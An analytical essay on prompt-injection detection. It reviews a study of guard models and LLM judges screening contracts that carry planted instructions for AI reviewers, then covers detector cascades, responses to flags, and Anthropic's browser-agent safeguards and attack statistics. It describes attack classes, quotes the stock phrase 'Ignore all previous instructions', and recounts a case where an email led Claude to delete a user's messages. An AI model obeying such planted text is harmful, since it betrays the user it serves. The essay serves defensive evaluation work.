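*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) compares a keyword filter, eleven guard models and two LLM judges on the same commercial contracts, with and without planted text meant to mislead an AI reviewer. All three authors work for Ivo AI, which sells AI contract review, including a tool inside Microsoft Word that points out risks and suggests edits (Jung, 2026, *Ivo Raises $55M to Bring AI Contract Intelligence*). The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion that large language models can screen contracts safely. But others can check much of the work, because the team published its planted texts and prompts and ran the main tests on public as well as private contracts.

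### Why contracts are hard to screen

In contract review, a company asks a language model questions about a contract the other side wrote, such as whether it promises a particular level of service. The other side may benefit from a wrong answer. An agent can often skip a suspicious web page, but it can't skip the untrusted text here because that is what it has to review. Removing a flagged contract leaves the model with nothing to review, and removing only the flagged passage may delete a binding clause. Heimann and colleagues recommend alerting a human lawyer instead.

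Contracts are also full of legitimate commands. Most clauses state what someone must or must not do, and some may now contain instructions for AI reviewers. A detector that flags every instruction, or even just every instruction to a machine, will flag legitimate clauses.

There are few documented attacks on contract review, but people have tried something similar in court. According to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*, a Brazilian labor court found in May 2026 that two lawyers had put an instruction in a filing telling the court's AI system to treat it lightly. The system flagged the passage before the model processed it, and the court fined the lawyers about US$16,000. In Connecticut, a man representing himself used white 4-point type to tell any AI reviewer to agree with him. The judge noticed the text on a printout. Smith (2026) points out in *Mitigating The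 Risks Of Prompt Injection* that the reader most likely to run such a document through AI is the opposing lawyer, not the judge.

### The taxonomy and the test

Heimann and colleagues divide attacks into two branches. In unauthorized review direction, the attacker tells the reviewer what to conclude, leave out or cite. In an unauthorized scope claim, the attacker states that the matter is already settled or outside the review, without giving any instruction. The planted texts in the main test all concern whether the contract commits anyone to measurable service targets, such as guaranteed uptime.

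| Class | Texts | What the planted text does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 2 | Tells the model to ignore its instructions and answer "false" or give no answer |
| Forged system message | 1 | Poses as an earlier stage of the software that has already settled the answer |
| Forged delimiters | 1 | Pretends that the contract has ended and new instructions have begun |
| Drafting note | 1 | Poses as an editor's leftover note telling review tools to record "false" |
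| Contract clause | 2 | Orders any AI reviewer, in legal language, to record no commitments or no finding |
| Evidence capture | 1 | Requires every summary to cite one section as its only source |
| Scope directive | 1 | Declares the service terms out of scope and tells summaries to omit them |
| Scope claim | 3 | States that lawyers have already settled the matter, or that a side letter covers it |

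Guard models ought to catch the nine attacks in the first seven classes. The scope claims are harder to catch because they are plain statements of fact, and some of a contract's terms may really be in another document. A detector has only the text on the page, so it faces the difficulty that OpenAI compares to detecting a lie.

The team also wrote two harmless insertions as controls. One is an ordinary clause about how to deliver notices. The other instructs any AI system reviewing the document to include the contract's effective date in every summary.

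The comparison used 683 private contracts from a working review service and 510 public contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The median contract has about 6,400 tokens, but most of the guard models process only 512 at a time. The team therefore split each contract into passages, typically about 13, and flagged the whole contract if any passage scored above the default threshold of 0.5, so each passage added another chance of a false alarm.

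To measure detection, the team planted each of the nine attacks in 60 contracts from each collection, making 540 altered contracts per collection, and compared each altered contract's score with the original's. The resulting measure, paired AUC, is the share of pairs in which the altered contract scores higher. Pairing was necessary because some detectors' scores depended almost entirely on the contract. On the private contracts, 97.6% of the variation in ProtectAI v2's scores came from which contract was used, and practically none came from which text was planted.

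### How the detectors did

The keyword filter had five patterns, covering phrases that tell a model to ignore, disregard, forget, override or not follow its earlier instructions. The team wrote the patterns before running them on any contract. The filter gives no score, so it has no AUC.

| Detector | Harmless private contracts flagged | Harmless public contracts flagged | Paired AUC, private | Paired AUC, public |
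|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 0.29% | 0% | none | none |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0% | 0% | 0.513 | 0.493 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98% | 4.12% | 0.648 | 0.682 |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.700 | 0.795 |
| Horizon-Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.898 | 0.888 |
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100% | 0.681 | 0.563 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.982 | 0.969 |
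| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The keyword filter flagged 2 of the 683 private contracts and none of the public ones. It caught both direct overrides wherever they appeared and missed the other seven attacks, so its recall was 22.2%. This figure depends heavily on the mix of attacks. If four of the nine had been direct overrides with the same stock phrase, the filter's recall would have been 44%.

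None of the guard models beat the filter on both measures. At their default thresholds, they flagged from 0% to 100% of harmless contracts. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none only because it gave nearly everything a low score. Horizon-Labs caught more attacks than the filter. With its threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 38.0% of attacks in private contracts and 31.5% in public ones, and a company that could accept that false alarm rate might reasonably prefer it.

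Some of that success is less impressive because Horizon-Labs also tended to score contracts higher after a harmless insertion, with paired AUCs of 0.833 and 0.729. To a large extent, it was detecting any change to the contract, hostile or not.

The two LLM judges did far better. They were prompted to judge whether a passage contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader, using a two-part test based on an instruction's target and its effect. Opus gave every attacked contract a higher score than its original. Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, nearly matched that result.

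The judges' false positive rates are supposed to cover every contract in each collection, but no whole number of contracts out of 683 makes 1.67%, and none out of 510 makes 5.00%. The rates match one and three contracts out of 60, so the judges probably read only the 60 contracts chosen for the attacks. Zero false alarms in 60 contracts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%, which would be far too high where attacks are rare. Opus's true rate may well be much lower, but showing that would require testing it on more harmless contracts.

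### Changing the function and the wording separately

A detector could catch attacks by recognizing either what they ask for or how attackers usually write. To separate these two explanations, Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences, one for each combination of the options below (6 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 7).

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Function (6) | Omit a subject, report something false, cite only one section, record no finding, skip re-analysis, or harmlessly include the effective date |
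| Addressee (2) | "You" or any AI system reviewing the agreement |
| Verb (2) | "Must" or the more legal "shall" |
| Opening (3) | None, "Ignore all previous instructions" or "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" |
| Topic (7) | Seven contract subjects |

Because every combination of the five factors was present, the team could change one and hold the other four fixed. The most informative measure is the percentage of harmful sentences that a detector flagged minus the percentage of harmless ones it flagged. A perfect detector would score 100 points, and one that ignored a sentence's function would score zero.

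| Detector | Harmful minus harmless flagged | Score change from "Ignore all previous instructions" | Score change from naming an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.9 points | +0.066 | +0.084 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.3 points | +0.105 | +0.095 |
| Wolf Defender | 27.9 points | +0.628 | −0.256 |
| TestSavant | 13.6 points | +0.867 | −0.118 |
| PIGuard | 3.8 points | +0.752 | −0.002 |
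| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | −0.5 points | +0.900 | −0.065 |
| Horizon-Labs | −4.3 points | +0.526 | +0.158 |

Wolf Defender was the best guard model, but it did far worse than Opus. Horizon-Labs had the highest paired AUC of any guard model but flagged the harmless sentences slightly more often than the harmful ones. Three other guard models, not in the table, gave almost every sentence a score above 0.99, so a change in wording could hardly raise the score.

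The stock phrase moved the guard models' scores far more than anything else did. The judges' scores were already high without it, so they had less room to rise. The legal opening made little difference to most guard models, but it raised ProtectAI v2's score by 0.463, almost exactly as much as the stock phrase did. That is a problem for a detector used on contracts, where "notwithstanding" is a common word. Naming an AI system lowered several guard models' scores, even though text addressed to a machine is, if anything, more suspicious than text addressed to "you".

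Most of the harmful sentences that the guard models caught ordered an omission. PIGuard flagged 60.7% of these sentences, 21.4% of the next most flagged kind, and at most 7.1% of each of the other three kinds. ProtectAI v1 correctly flagged 29 sentences, 28 of which ordered an omission.

These models might have learned to recognize omission orders in general, or only the team's phrasing of them. To find out, the team had GPT-6 Astra Light write 48 new attacks on four other contract questions, each with a harmless partner of similar length and wording. The team showed it real clauses as examples of style, but not the taxonomy or the existing attacks. Most guard models did about as well as before, but PIGuard and ProtectAI v1 did much worse. Those two had apparently learned specific phrases, which makes them more like a long keyword list than their architecture suggests.

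The comparison favors the judges in one respect, because people who knew the taxonomy wrote the judges' prompt, while the guard models had to use whatever definition they had learned in training. But an LLM judge can take a new definition in plain language, which is a real advantage that a company with an unusual kind of document would want to use.

### How a long passage hides an instruction

A guard model reads up to 512 tokens and gives the whole passage one score. A hostile sentence may take up 30 of those tokens, with ordinary contract language in the rest. The model can miss the attack because it doesn't recognize the sentence even on its own, or because it recognizes the sentence on its own but not within the surrounding text.

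Heimann and colleagues told these cases apart by scoring each planted text on its own and then inside contracts. The table covers the four attacks that read like ordinary prompt injection (the overrides and the two kinds of forgery). The last column includes only attacks that the model flagged on their own, inserted into contracts that it had not already flagged.

| Guard model | Attacks flagged alone | Contracts flagged with those attacks inside |
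|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 4 of 4 | 99% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2 of 4 | 90% |
| Wolf Defender | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| PIGuard | 4 of 4 | 54% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3 of 4 | 2% |

Detection dropped most clearly for ProtectAI v1, which caught three of the attacks when they were shown alone but missed nearly all of them in context. Horizon-Labs showed almost no drop even though it reads passages of 2,048 tokens, so passage length alone doesn't determine the size of the drop.

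For the five attacks written in contract language, detection failed even before the attacks were inserted into contracts. Wolf Defender and the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of them on their own, and PIGuard flagged one. Horizon-Labs recognized two and flagged 54% of the contracts containing them, but it also flagged 38% of contracts with harmless insertions. Only Prompt Guard 1 and the two models that flagged everything recognized any of the scope claims.

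Shorter passages might preserve more of the signal, but there would be more passages that could raise false alarms, and some guard models handle short text badly. The team took 300 starting points in the private contracts and scored unaltered text of 24 different lengths from each. The models from deepset and DistilBERT flagged nearly everything once passages reached 16 to 24 tokens, less than a full sentence. Prompt Guard 1's flag rate instead fell by 37.3 points as passages grew from 64 to 96 tokens.

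The LLM judges also read contracts in 512-token passages, so their better results didn't come from seeing more context.

### Using Opus to check Haiku's alarms

Haiku's main weakness was the harmless request for the effective date. It flagged 80% of the private contracts containing that request, while Opus flagged none. Yet Haiku had done well on similar requests in the 504-sentence experiment, where its 94.3-point margin means it flagged at most 5.7% of the harmless sentences. Even a capable judge can therefore treat a sentence differently inside a contract, so tests on isolated sentences may misrepresent how well either kind of detector works.

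The team's solution was a cascade in which Haiku reads everything and Opus checks only what Haiku flags. On the private contracts, it caught 90.0% of the nine attacks, the same as Haiku alone, and flagged no harmless contracts and none of the harmless requests. The team also tried a cheaper fix, counting only the flags that Haiku was at least 95% confident about, but recall fell to 84.4% and the detector still flagged 65% of the contracts with the harmless request.

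The cascade cost 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone, while using Opus for everything cost 6.5 times as much as the cascade. Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 at $5 per million input tokens, and the private contracts averaged 7,232 tokens, so reading 10,000 of them with Opus would cost at least about $360, not counting the instructions sent with each passage or the replies. If the ratio held, the cascade would cost at least about $55.

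Heimann and colleagues calculated the costs on unaltered contracts, which Haiku seldom flags. If honest contracts start to often address AI reviewers, Haiku will send many more of them to Opus and the saving will shrink. The team also didn't measure delay, which matters more when a lawyer is waiting for an answer.

The cascade may do worse on scope claims. Haiku caught more of them than Opus did, so discarding whatever Opus rejects will lose some of Haiku's correct flags. Opus may have missed some because it followed its prompt too literally: the two-part test requires an instruction, and a scope claim doesn't contain one. A separate question about claims of prior approval might work better, but the team didn't try that.

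### What carries over to other settings

The guard models would probably also fail on other documents, at least long formal ones. They failed on both collections, and anyone can repeat the public half of the test. Biswas also found that guard models missed most hijacks in emails and tables.

The guard models ranked differently when the attacks concerned another question about the same contracts. When the topic changed from service targets to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's paired AUC rose from 0.369 to 0.765 and deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631. PIGuard replaced Horizon-Labs as the best guard model, with 0.884.

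Results from agent benchmarks are equally poor predictors of performance on contracts. Liu tested several of the same guard models on agents' tool outputs. Here is the share of attacks the models caught in each study, with thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate.

| Guard model | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Private contracts | Public contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
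| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 4.6% | 31.3% |

Part of the drop comes from applying the 1% limit to whole contracts, which requires a stricter threshold for each passage. But Wolf Defender's fall from 90.8% to about 2% is too large for a company to rely on an agent benchmark when choosing a filter for contracts, or on a contract benchmark when choosing one for agents.

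The contract study supports using a strong LLM judge with a definition suited to the documents, but it doesn't show that LLM judges beat guard models in general. Liu's two small judges caught 54 to 78% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best guard models did. The Claude judges in the contract study are more capable models and had a prompt written for the task, and the study doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

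The number of attacks is also small. Each collection had 540 altered contracts, but they used the same nine attack texts, repeated word for word. A detector that misses one text everywhere loses 11 points of recall, and adding or removing one stock phrase changes the keyword filter's recall by the same amount. The contracts were all in English and mostly followed US practice.

Default thresholds explain some of the high false positive rates, but not the low paired AUCs. The test may also have been easier for the keyword filter than real use would be. PDF conversion had left stray spaces inside words in at least 90% of the sampled contracts. If a planted phrase had the same stray spaces, a pattern that matches whole words could miss it.

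The largest uncertainty is whether anyone attacks contracts in these ways. Résumés are the nearest comparison, because there too the model's task is to assess the untrusted document itself. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text meant to influence screening. More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. The applicants had hidden lists of skills, invented experience or wording from job advertisements, and some did so in 2019, before language models commonly screened résumés.

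General detectors did poorly against this. In a test with 100 confirmed cases among 10,000 résumés, PromptArmor caught 7 and Prompt Guard caught 5. A third detector, DataSentinel, caught 87 but flagged nearly every résumé. Zhang and colleagues had more success by checking the PDF for tiny or background-colored text and asking a language model about only those passages. An estimated 86% of the résumés flagged this way were real cases.

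The contract study left out hidden text and false statements that give no instruction, on the grounds that other parts of the review software should deal with them. If people who tamper with contracts behave like job applicants, most real attacks will be of those kinds. The keyword filter's 22% and the cascade's 90% would then be of little use in predicting how many attacks a company would catch.

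## Real-time use, and how far to rely on it

Speed and price limit which detectors are practical for an agent that reads dozens of web pages and emails in one task, because it has to wait for the detector each time. A lawyer using software to screen a contract can wait a minute, but an agent would repeat that delay for every page and email.

### The time and cost of checking everything

Suppose an agent reads 40 items in sequence, and a detector checks each one first. At 10 milliseconds per item, the detector adds 0.4 seconds to the task, which hardly anyone would notice. An LLM judge that takes one second per item adds 40 seconds. Mirror's classifier took about a third of a millisecond per text, and the models in Rai's test took 6 to 88 milliseconds, so delay is mainly a problem with LLM judges.

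Judges also cost more. If each item has 5,000 tokens, the judge reads 200,000 tokens per task. That costs $1 at the launch price of Opus 4.8, not counting the judge's instructions and replies. A company whose agents do 10,000 tasks a day would pay $10,000 a day, nearly all of it for checking harmless pages.

A system can hide some of the delay by scoring several items at once. It can also let the agent read an item while the judge is still scoring it, and hold back the agent's next action until the judge finishes. If the judge then flags the item, the system has to discard whatever the agent wrote after reading it.

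### What a cascade saves and what it loses

A cascade reduces these costs by sending only some items to the expensive detector. If the first check costs c₁ per item, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share s of all items, then

average cost = c₁ + s × c₂

If the first check takes 10 milliseconds per item and passes 5% of items to a judge that takes 1,000, the average is 60 milliseconds per item. The agent with 40 items would wait 2.4 seconds in total instead of 40, mostly for the two items sent to the judge.

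Since nearly all items are harmless, s, the share of items the first check flags, is close to that check's false positive rate. A first check that suits one kind of text may therefore save little time on another. ProtectAI v2 flagged 40% of ordinary emails and tables in Biswas's test, and at that rate the average time would rise to 410 milliseconds.

The recall of the cascade is

recall = R₁ × R₂

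where R₁ is the first check's recall and R₂ is the share of the hostile texts it passes on that the second check also flags. If these are 90% and 95%, the cascade catches 85.5% of attacks. Even a perfect judge would only raise this to 90%, because it never sees the attacks that the first check missed.

The usual remedy is to lower the first threshold, which works only if the missed attacks score just below the old one. If passing on 20% of items raised R₁ to 98%, the cascade would catch 93% of attacks at an average of 210 milliseconds. But the guard models that Biswas tested scored most of their missed attacks near zero, where most harmless texts also score, so a threshold low enough to include those attacks could send almost everything to the judge.

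False positive rates also multiply, which helps a lot when attacks are rare. If the first check flags 5% of harmless texts and the judge wrongly confirms 2% of those, the cascade flags 0.1% of harmless texts. Among a million pages with 100 hostile ones, it would flag about 1,000 harmless pages and 86 hostile ones. That is a precision of 8%, compared with 0.9% for the single detector in the earlier example. The real gain is probably smaller, because the harmless texts that reach the judge are those that look most like attacks, and the judge is likely to misclassify more of them than it would in a random sample.

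The Haiku and Opus cascade for contracts worked this way. A company can also do the opposite, acting on whatever the first check flags and sending everything else to the second. Recall is then R₁ + (1 − R₁) × R₂, where R₂ is now the second check's recall on the attacks the first one missed. A keyword filter that catches 20% of attacks, followed by a classifier that catches 80% of the rest, would catch 84%. This arrangement makes sense when both checks are cheap, since the second check reads nearly every item and the company saves almost nothing. The second check's false alarms also add to those of the first.

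### Responding to a flag

The same detector can be useful or unbearable depending on what the system does with its flags.

| Response | Effect on a real attack | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block the task | Stops it | The user loses the work |
| Remove the passage | Keeps it from the model | The agent may lack something it needs |
| Warn the model | May or may not stop it | Usually small |
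| Ask the user | Depends on the user's judgment | An interruption |

A little arithmetic helps in choosing between them. Let p be the probability that a text is hostile, H the harm a successful attack would do, e the share of attacks that a response prevents, and C the cost of using that response on a harmless text. The response is worthwhile if

p × e × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a successful attack costs $200, and let p be the probability that a given text is an attack. If blocking prevents every attack and a false alarm wastes $2 of work, blocking is worthwhile once p is above about 1%. If a warning prevents only half of attacks but a false alarm costs 5 cents, a warning is worthwhile once p is above 0.05%. One detector can therefore trigger a warning at a low score and a block at a high one. These thresholds require a real probability, and guard models' raw scores are not probabilities,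 so a company would have to estimate p from its own labeled data.

Asking the user what to do about each alarm works badly if most alarms are false. At a precision of 0.9%, the user would see about 110 false alarms for every genuine one and would probably start approving everything. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, doubts that it is reasonable to expect end users to make good decisions about these risks.

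OpenAI uses a narrower check, called Safe Url, which looks for cases where ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. Most people can decide whether to share a piece of information with a website, even if they couldn't tell whether a page contains a prompt injection.

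Some systems respond to a flag by handing the request to a different model, which can create a new weakness. Anthropic describes a case in its September 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Fable 5.1. Separate classifiers look for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests and pass them to earlier Claude models. In a test of browser attacks, sessions that had switched models made up about 16% of attempts but 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Nearly all of those 21 succeeded against Opus 4.8, which is less resistant to prompt injection, so the safeguard against dangerous requests had made the system somewhat more vulnerable to injection.

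### How Anthropic screens a browser agent

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Claude operate a user's web browser. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, one classifier checks incoming content for injection attempts, and another checks every action before it runs. When a classifier flags a risk, the system blocks the action or pauses for the user's approval. Anthropic also trains the model to refuse malicious instructions, blocks some kinds of website, and requires confirmation for some risky steps, such as downloading a file. The action classifier has access to the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy, which reduces the user's privacy.

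Jeffrey, in *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate*, describes an attack from the original tests in which an email posing as a message from the user's employer told Claude to delete the user's messages for "security reasons". Claude, running without safeguards, deleted them without asking. The content classifier could have detected the instruction in the email. If it didn't, the action classifier could still have detected that Claude was about to delete messages the user hadn't asked it to delete.

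Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat the two classifiers independently. They act at different points, but their errors may still be related. If one misses 20% of attacks and the other misses 10%, together they miss 2% if their errors are unrelated, and up to 10% if the same attacks get past both. An invented permission could get an attack past both, because it makes the email look routine and the action look authorized.

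Other companies also combine several defenses. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses hardened system prompts, spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart, and a detection tool called Prompt Shields.

Anthropic now relies on its classifiers more than it did at first. Willison noted that when Anthropic launched the extension in August 2025, it did not recommend letting Claude act without human intervention. Today, when the extension's side panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork (another Anthropic agent product), it approves actions automatically by default and pauses only when its own screening finds a reason to.

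### Browser attacks since August 2025

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent since the launch. The safeguards in this table are those available at the time, and the 2026 figures are for models that reason before they answer.

| Published | Model | Test | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Model in the preview | 123 cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
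| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 2.09% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

The attack success rates without safeguards don't show a steady trend, because the tests changed. Opus 4.8 did far worse without safeguards than the earlier Opus 4.5, but it faced different attacks. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. In the July test, Opus 5 was much more resistant than Opus 4.8 without safeguards. With safeguards, the difference almost disappeared, because only one of about 1,290 attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded.

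When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the safeguards from the first preview lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the new ones lowered it to 1.4%. The company had improved both the classifiers and the way the system guides the model after a flag, so the figures can't show how much of the gain came from better detection.

The 2026 browser figures have a similar problem. The safeguarded version, which Anthropic calls auto mode, combines the content classifier with the action classifier, so nobody outside the company can tell how many attacks the content classifier stopped. The results also cover only attacks, so readers can't tell how much harmless work the safeguards interrupt.

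The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title on the July results, in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. That is too few scenarios to support the title. Even if they were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, attackers could still succeed within ten attempts in up to about 2.3% of cases. The scenarios weren't a random sample, and in the September test Anthropic's team had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7.

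On every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick and repetitive work, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in adaptive coding and computer-use tests but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on another benchmark. Companies that save money by running an agent on a small model may need the filter more.

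### What the content classifier does alone

Attackers who adapt to a filter get past it much more often than tests with a fixed set of attacks suggest. Anthropic therefore reports a deliberately harsh test for coding agents, in which an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. This test measures the content classifier without the action classifier.

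| Model | Successful attempts, no classifier | Successful attempts, with classifier | Scenarios with a success, no classifier | Scenarios with a success, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

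For Opus 5, the classifier cut the number of successful attempts by 80%. That would matter a great deal against an attacker with only one chance, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic considers the test far easier for the attacker than real conditions, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone notices them.

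The classifier helped Sonnet 5 much less, cutting successful attempts by only 19%. One possible reason is that Sonnet 5 already resists most of the attacks the classifier can recognize, so the attacks that still fool the model tend to get past the classifier too. If so, a detector that works well with a weak model may add little to a strong one, and a company can't predict how a model and a detector will do together by multiplying the model's failure rate by the detector's miss rate.

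The Fable 5.1 figures mostly describe Opus 4.8, because the cybersecurity classifier redirected about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to that model. In the run without the content classifier, all the successful attacks came from those redirected requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

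1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On a benchmark from Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, according to Anthropic's July system card. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the rate for 15 attempts would be 3.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even a 0.15% chance per attempt would give 2.2%.

The gap is larger for models that attackers defeat more often. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for up to 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives results for up to 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through its graphical interface.

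| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

Attempts are not independent because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 98% of situations are completely safe and each attempt succeeds 10% of the time in the other 2%. The average success rate is 0.2%, but 15 attempts succeed in only 1.6% of situations, because repeating an attack doesn't help in the safe ones. Most users therefore face less risk than the average suggests, but an attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed against an agent in a vulnerable situation.

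Safeguards slow this process but don't stop it. VentureBeat reports that they reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The setting matters even more, since the same model withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards.

An attacker can also send one message to many people's agents. If a hostile email goes to 100,000 agents and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, an average of 200 will follow it. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent. But many agents run on the same model, so a real email would more likely fool either very few of them or a great many.

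A low rate also depends on the attacks in the test. When Gray Swan added newer attacks and scenarios to its benchmark, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 over 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in Anthropic's July card to 4.8% in its September card. Some older scenarios may also have become harder, since the later test included the switch to Opus 4.8. On the enlarged benchmark, the rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and between 24% and 53% for most models from other companies. These tests of Claude models used no injection-specific safeguards, so the low rates come mostly from the models' own resistance, and a detector has fewer attacks left to stop when the model is well trained.

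### How much to trust a filter

Anthropic treats detection as one layer among several. In November 2025, it wrote that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. It still strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage bank accounts, legal documents or medical information, and suggests a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. If a company with some of the best published results gives this advice, buying a detector isn't enough reason for other companies to give an agent access to such accounts.

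OpenAI puts more emphasis on limiting what a deceived agent can do. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and training can't prevent every mistake, so the employer caps refunds and flags suspicious cases. Suppose such an agent receives 10,000 fraudulent requests a year and grants 0.2% of them. With a limit of $50 per refund, the employer loses at most $1,000 a year. Without a limit, a single mistake could cost more than that.

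The two companies differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI also scans for injections and trains its models to refuse them, and Anthropic also restricts actions. A company that has to choose where to start will usually get more from removing an unnecessary permission than from a better detector. For example, removing an agent's ability to send email prevents it from leaking anything that way, however persuasive a hostile page is.

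Willison rejects the idea that a low enough failure rate makes browser agents safe. Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and could hardly imagine releasing such agents without completely reliable protection. Published rates have fallen a long way since, but the objection also applies to lower rates. An attacker can look for an attack that works, so the average over a test set may be a poor guide to the attack a user eventually faces.

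A standard of 100% would also rule out human assistants, who sometimes fall for fraud. But people differ, so a lie that deceives one employee may not deceive the next. Thousands of agents, however, may run on the same model behind the same filter. Anthropic similarly points out that one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarizes it. This makes Willison's standard more reasonable for actions that can't be undone, such as sending private files. It seems too strict for an agent that drafts replies for its user to read before sending.

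*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, attackers can easily write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The proof assumes that the filter has less computing power than the model it protects, and that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve. It shows that such models and prompts exist, not that they are common. It also concerns prompts that make a model produce harmful content, not hostile web pages, and it doesn't explain why today's guard models miss ordinary hijacks in emails. But it does mean that no amount of training data could guarantee that a small guard model will protect every larger model.

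Limits on a research agent's actions can't keep a false recommendation out of its report. To catch one, the system still has to assess the text the agent reads, even though detectors are least reliable on text that contains no instruction.
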